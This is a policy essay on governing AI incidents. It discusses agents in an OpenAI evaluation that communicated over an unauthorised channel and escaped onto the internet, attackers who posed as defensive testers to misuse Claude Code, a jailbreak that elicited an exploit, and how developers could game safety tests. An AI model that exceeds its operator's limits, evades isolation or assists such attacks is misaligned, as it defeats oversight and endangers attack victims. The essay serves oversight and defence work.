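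California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski also hold OpenAI responsible. They object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", because OpenAI had chosen to reduce the safeguards and had not isolated the environment properly. They say the models did what OpenAI had told them to do. METR's findings only partly fit this last claim, because the agents were not supposed to be communicating at all.

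An outside inspector could have checked the isolation before the evaluation began, but might have missed a flaw that nobody knew about. Monitoring the agents during the test would have been more likely to catch the failure, since messages among 1,200 supposedly separate agents were a clear sign that the isolation had failed. Earlier oversight could plausibly have prevented or shortened the attack, but only if it covered internal testing and someone had the authority to stop the run.

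### Criminals and spies using AI

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The group presented the attacks to the model as defensive testing, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group broke into a few of its targets. Earlier government tests might have shown that the model could do this work, but defenders need the same abilities. Anthropic found the group while the model was in use, so rules on monitoring accounts would have been more relevant than a review before release.

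A year later, AI-assisted attacks were more widespread. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the methods were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

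Japan's figures suggest a sharper increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Reports may have risen faster than attacks, because a single breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, and news coverage may make companies more willing to report. Investigators think many of the cases involved AI, but how much it contributed is unclear.

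An American approval requirement would have had little effect on foreign open-weight models. Stricter checks on customers could have reduced the resale of access to closed models. Ordinary security work would probably have prevented more of the harm than either measure, so the autumn attacks are stronger evidence for spending on defence than for restricting releases.

### Why the two errors are hard to compare

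The harm from a restriction usually appears quickly and falls on people who know what they have lost. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable within hours, and the company had every reason to publicise it. When a model helps with an attack, however, the victims may never learn which model was involved, or that the attackers used one at all.

A restriction that works also leaves little evidence of the harm it prevented. If officials were right to suspect that a China-linked group had used Mythos and might distill it, as Tech Policy Press notes, the order may have prevented some harm that figures on traffic or revenue would not show. The public evidence suggests that the order was a mistake but cannot prove it.

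Rare disasters make the comparison even harder. Suppose that allowing a certain kind of model creates a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, but there is a 90 percent chance of no disaster in ten years. It would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out a risk of that size with 95 percent confidence, so officials would have to estimate the risk from tests, smaller accidents and expert judgment.

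Cyberattacks have already caused large losses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. Costa Rica declared a national emergency because of ransomware in 2022, well before AI could run an attack.

Some harms of restriction are also slow and uncertain. An ally may spend years building an alternative to American models, and a security team may miss a flaw that attackers find later. The evidence from 2026 is therefore not enough to estimate how much harm a mistaken restriction or a mistaken permission does, and officials need both estimates to decide how likely danger must be before they restrict a model. The harms measured so far are fairly modest for both kinds of mistake. The argument for accepting many mistaken restrictions to avoid one mistaken permission depends on disasters that have not happened.

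### How far open models limit a restriction

Restricting a closed model is less useful if attackers can soon download one that is just as good. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap in hacking ability may be longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), while UK AISI had put it at four to five in its comparison.

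A few months can still make a large difference. When the British and American institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July, they gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious result in the test was using a flaw to run the model's own code. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 did this with none of the flaws, while the most capable closed models did it with about 20. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the difference for ordinary customers would be smaller.

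Delaying a closed model's public release does little to help defenders once an equally capable open model is available. Suppose a developer finishes a closed model today and an equally capable open one will appear in three months regardless. If selected defenders get the closed model now and the public gets it in a month, defenders have one month before attackers can try to misuse the public version and three months before attackers can download the open one. If officials instead withhold the closed model from the public for six months, defenders still have only three months before attackers can use the open one, and ordinary users wait another three months for little benefit.

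The lead would be longer if open developers train on the closed model's answers, because delaying its release would then delay them too. American officials accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of training on Fable's answers. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the timing made any influence from Fable unlikely, according to Just Security. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Fable returned, and Fable had previously been online for only three days.

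How much a delay helps also depends on how fast defenders can repair software. Suppose they know of 10,000 serious flaws and can fix 3,000 a month. If they have one month before attackers get a similar model, 7,000 flaws would remain unfixed. If they have three months, 1,000 would remain. But if they can fix only 500 a month, 8,500 would remain even after three months. In that case, paying for more repairs could do more good than extending the delay.

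Governments could also try to restrict open models, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on published weights work only at "the right chokepoints". In July, amid reports that Washington might limit access to Chinese models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A ban on American use would mainly affect law-abiding users. Intervening through cloud companies may work better, because K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is so large that many attackers would have to rent computers to run it. Cloud companies could check their customers and watch for attacks, though a well-funded group could still use its own machines.

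A short delay helps only if the right defenders have the model while everyone else waits. The June order did the opposite by taking Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners. The limited release of GPT-5.6 came closer, but it also made many defenders wait.

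## Can the response to a danger be fixed in advance?

Bailey wants a severity scale linked to a response ladder, so that officials would not have to improvise after another alarm like the one over Fable. He also asks who would decide, on what evidence, and with what notice and recourse. A draft of the scale exists, but the ladder and the procedure for using it are still mostly missing.

### The draft jailbreak severity scale

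Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable returned in July, and still called it an early draft on its page in late November. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The CJS scale covers only hacking and runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Whoever scores a jailbreak rates it on four criteria and adds up the ratings.

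Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public models. The top rating, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The rating drops if the model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the ones that work. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

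Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability rates zero.

Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first prompt rates high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries rates low. This criterion concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak can be very easy to use and still help only beginners.

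Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full rating, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. The rule on confidentiality seems too generous. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of Fable's release, so others could probably have found it soon afterwards, yet it would rate zero for as long as Amazon kept it confidential.

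The total sets a minimum level. Scorers can raise it, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. This stops a developer from arguing a score down, but it also gives an official who wants to act a way to push the score up.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw. Each score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

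A moving baseline could also hide a danger that several companies share. If five companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, each can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero. That score correctly reflects how little withdrawing one model would achieve, but all five companies still need to fix the danger.

### Scoring the June jailbreak twice

The government never published a score, so the score in the right-hand column below is inferred from David Sacks's claim that the bypass gave access to Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The ratings are illustrative and assume that each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, with totals of 1–4 rated low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical. The draft's point tables may set different boundaries.

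| | Anthropic's account | Government's account (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker public models reproduced the reported results | 4: users could reach abilities that no other public model had |
| Breadth | 1: several vulnerabilities and one exploit | 4: the bypass worked for hacking in general |
| Ease of weaponization | 2: a guess, since Anthropic gave no figures on effort | 3: Sacks said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable |
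| Discoverability | 0: Amazon did not publish the technique | 0: same reason |
| Result | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Total of 11, or CJS-3 |

The scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain and breadth. To justify a score of 4 for capability gain, officials would have had to name the tools they were comparing Fable with. Anthropic could then have produced its comparison with weaker models, perhaps that afternoon, instead of publishing it 18 days later.

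That comparison could not have shown what else the technique might unlock. A scorer can rate the examples in a report or everything the method makes possible, and the second takes much more testing. The scale also does not cover the suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, which concerns who had access to the model. If that suspicion was the main reason for the order, a low jailbreak score would at least have put pressure on officials to give their real reason.

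The government's concern also has some basis in Anthropic's own documents. Alongside the scale, the company published a list of what Fable's classifiers should block. The list rates finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write an exploit, so by that list a safeguard had failed, even though the failure gave attackers no new ability. Officials may have been reacting to the failure itself, while Anthropic was looking at its consequences.

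The result can also depend heavily on one judgement. If Anthropic's capability gain score were 1 instead of 0, the total would be 4, which is still low. But for a jailbreak with full marks on the other three criteria, the same change would raise the result from CJS-0 to CJS-4 under these assumed bands. The partners should test their point tables for jumps like this before anyone attaches legal consequences to them.

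### Lessons from CVSS

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 specification (2023) divides the ratings into four groups. The base group covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. The threat group covers changing facts, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw. The environmental group covers the organisation that has the flaw, and the supplemental group adds context without changing the score.

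Organisations often use the base score alone, which measures how bad a flaw could be but not how likely anyone is to exploit it. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding information about threats and the user's own systems. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because none of its four criteria covers whether attackers are already using the technique.

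People also apply CVSS inconsistently. In a 2023 study, Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate flaws they had rated before, and 68 percent gave different severity ratings the second time. Jailbreaks should be harder to score, since a model may answer the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next. Having two people score each jailbreak independently, and publishing a range when they disagree, would make the scores less likely to seem more precise than they are.

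CVSS has already been the basis for a response ladder. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. But attackers never use most flaws, including many with high scores, so in 2021 CISA added a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, with separate deadlines. A ladder for AI should also let evidence of real attacks trigger a response, whatever the score.

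### An illustrative response ladder

Anthropic has so far promised a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. It would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity, and it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. The ladder below adds responses for the other severity levels and includes the government's part. Its deadlines are examples.

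| Level | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Records the report | Does nothing |
| CJS-1 | Fixes the problem within 30 days | Receives a monthly summary |
| CJS-2 | Tells CAISI within a day and fixes the problem within a week | Repeats the attack |
| CJS-3 | Blocks the affected kind of request until it has a fix | Tests the jailbreak within three days and can order the block for up to seven |
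| CJS-4 | Limits the model to known users, or withdraws it | Can order either at once for up to three days |

Under Anthropic's score, the company would have recorded Amazon's report and kept Fable online. Under the inferred government score, Fable would have stopped answering hacking requests but stayed available for everything else. That was probably feasible, since Anthropic can adjust how many borderline requests its classifiers block, though it would have inconvenienced defenders. Neither score would have justified also withdrawing Mythos 5, since a way around Fable's safeguards did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous.

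### The emergency procedure

A ladder of responses fixed in advance must specify whose score counts. A score from CAISI or evidence of an attack in progress could trigger government action. Until CAISI has a score, officials could act on the higher of two competing scores for three days, after which CAISI's result would apply. This would favour caution briefly without letting an untested claim keep a model offline for weeks.

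One named official should make the decision, with a deputy for when that person is unavailable. The Commerce secretary is a plausible choice, since several bills in Congress would give that office emergency powers. Reports should also go to one place, which the Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system could provide.

The longer a restriction lasts, the stronger the evidence for it should be. A credible report might justify three days at CJS-4. To go beyond that, officials should have to show that government testers repeated the attack and that it gave users something they could not get from other public models.

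The developer should receive a written notice that identifies the model, the behaviour and the evidence, with any classified details in a separate annex for cleared staff. At CJS-3, the developer could have 24 hours to respond before an order took effect. At CJS-4, the order could take effect before the developer responded if attackers were already using the jailbreak.

Narrow measures also depend on preparation by the developer. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp the scope of an AI incident could lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". It wants developers to be able to see what a system is doing and contain it. In June, Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners. If a developer can switch off one ability or cut off one group of customers, officials can order that instead of a broader suspension.

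American courts offer a model for the expiry date. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge needs good cause to extend it. Expiry dates work less well when renewal is easy. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since it was declared in 1979. Any extension of an AI order should therefore require new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the department that issued it.

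An appeal must be decided quickly to be useful. Airlines can get a ruling in five days, but a three-day order would expire before then, so an appeal at CJS-4 would mainly protect a developer against renewal of the order. Customers should also be able to appeal, because a developer that depends on officials' goodwill may choose not to.

Officials will sometimes face a danger that the ladder does not fit. They could depart from it if they explained why in writing to Congress. That would leave room for judgement, but each departure would be visible and later decision-makers could learn from it.

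### Models that act without instructions

Jailbreaks are only one kind of danger. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

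The definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, so Amazon's jailbreak would not count. The July break-ins fit much better, because the practices include limiting agents to intended communication channels and approved network addresses, and OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face used an unauthorised message board and got out onto the internet. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company.

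Under the practices, each company would write a policy that sets out its response to defined scenarios, and software would enforce it automatically. This is a response ladder inside the company, and it could stop an agent faster than any official could. Companies would also notify the government. But the practices are voluntary, and the three agencies left common severity scores to future work. Until those scores exist, two companies could grade the same break-in differently.

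NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists plans to update the agency's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. It also identifies a need to clarify the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

The government's rules for its own computer systems already solve part of the problem. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), federal civilian agencies must report an incident within an hour and can analyze its cause later. CISA then assesses the potential impact and calculates a severity score that corresponds to fixed levels. The highest, "Emergency", covers imminent threats to wide-scale critical infrastructure, government stability or American lives.

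The same division of work would suit AI. A developer would send transcripts and basic facts immediately, without deciding how bad the incident was, and CAISI would score its severity. This would prevent the developer from underrating its own problem, though CAISI would need enough staff to respond at night and on weekends.

### Measuring uplift

On 24 November, NIST published a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its users. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is essentially the same as capability gain on the jailbreak scale, so an agreed way to measure it could settle disputes like the one between Anthropic and the government.

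The most direct method is to randomly divide people into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift.

Such experiments need many participants. Suppose 10 percent succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the model made no difference. They would need roughly 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

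Uplift experiments have to happen before release, because nobody can recruit 400 suitable people in the three days after an alarm. The experiments have to use a version of the model without safeguards, so that officials already know the most a jailbreak could expose. In an emergency, CAISI would rely on faster automated comparisons between models.

### Standards that age

Critics argue that AI changes too fast for fixed standards. Some standards do age quickly, such as California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a developer two years from now could use about 1.1 × 10^25 operations to match a model that needs 10^26 today, and the law would not cover the new model.

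A hacking test can become too easy within months, but a 24-hour notice period or a right of appeal works the same way however capable the model is. The jailbreak scale is an intermediate case. It compares a jailbreak with current tools, so its baseline updates automatically, but somebody has to keep the list of tools current. The risk of going out of date is therefore a strong reason not to fix particular tests and numbers for years, but a weak reason not to fix the procedure.

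Companies may also learn to satisfy a standard without reducing the danger. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only during emissions tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could do something similar, with less deceit, by training its classifiers to block the exact prompts in a jailbreak report while close variants still worked. Testers can publish the rule but make this harder by keeping the test questions secret and changing them often.

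### Perplexity as a limit

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how hard it is to choose one number. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's capabilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Downes (2026), in a work of the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. This resembles a response ladder for whole generations of models.

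OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss over all tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one.

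Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's openness and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he argues that loss makes a poor limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. He also argues that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, because the measure does not count that stage.

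OpenAI's own figures support the first criticism. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

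Mowshowitz also notes that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is about 7.4. The other uses 800 longer tokens, so its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2. The second model looks worse, so a developer could stay within a limit by using longer tokens. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but not the one caused by the shift to reinforcement learning.

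According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed basing the limits on loss together with other measurements, which partly answers these objections. A developer would find it harder to distort several measures at once. Perplexity could give an early warning before later training begins, and the results of hacking or research tests could then determine what the developer may do with the finished model.

Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair if each company decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if an outsider decides.

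Dario Amodei announced a simpler rule on the same day as the OpenAI essay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A fixed number of days can't be distorted the way a test score can. But the rule depends on what counts as a new model and what counts as using it, and outsiders would need access to Anthropic's internal records to check that it had waited.

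### What to put in a statute

An agency can update a rule faster than Congress can amend a law, but the rule may be meant to restrain the same official who writes it. A ladder that Commerce could change at will would have given Anthropic little protection in June. Congress should therefore specify the decision-maker, the evidence standard, the time limits and the appeal procedure in a statute. An agency could set the score that triggers each measure, and CAISI could update the tests and the list of comparison tools every few months.

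Existing laws differ on who can update their technical definitions. The EU's AI Act sets a computing threshold for models that may pose systemic risks and lets the Commission amend it. California's law has a state department recommend new definitions each year but leaves the decision to the legislature. The European approach suits technical thresholds better, since a legislature may take years to act on a recommendation.

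Commerce could not simply adopt the jailbreak scale and all its future versions. When a federal regulation incorporates an outside standard, it normally covers only the edition the government approved. This prevents Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google from changing their own legal duties by editing the scale, but each new edition would have to wait for another approval. Commerce could avoid some of that delay by putting the four criteria in its own rule and leaving the detailed scoring guide to CAISI.

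Any change to the scoring guide should apply only to jailbreaks reported after CAISI publishes the change. Otherwise, officials who disliked a low score could revise the guide until the same jailbreak scored higher.
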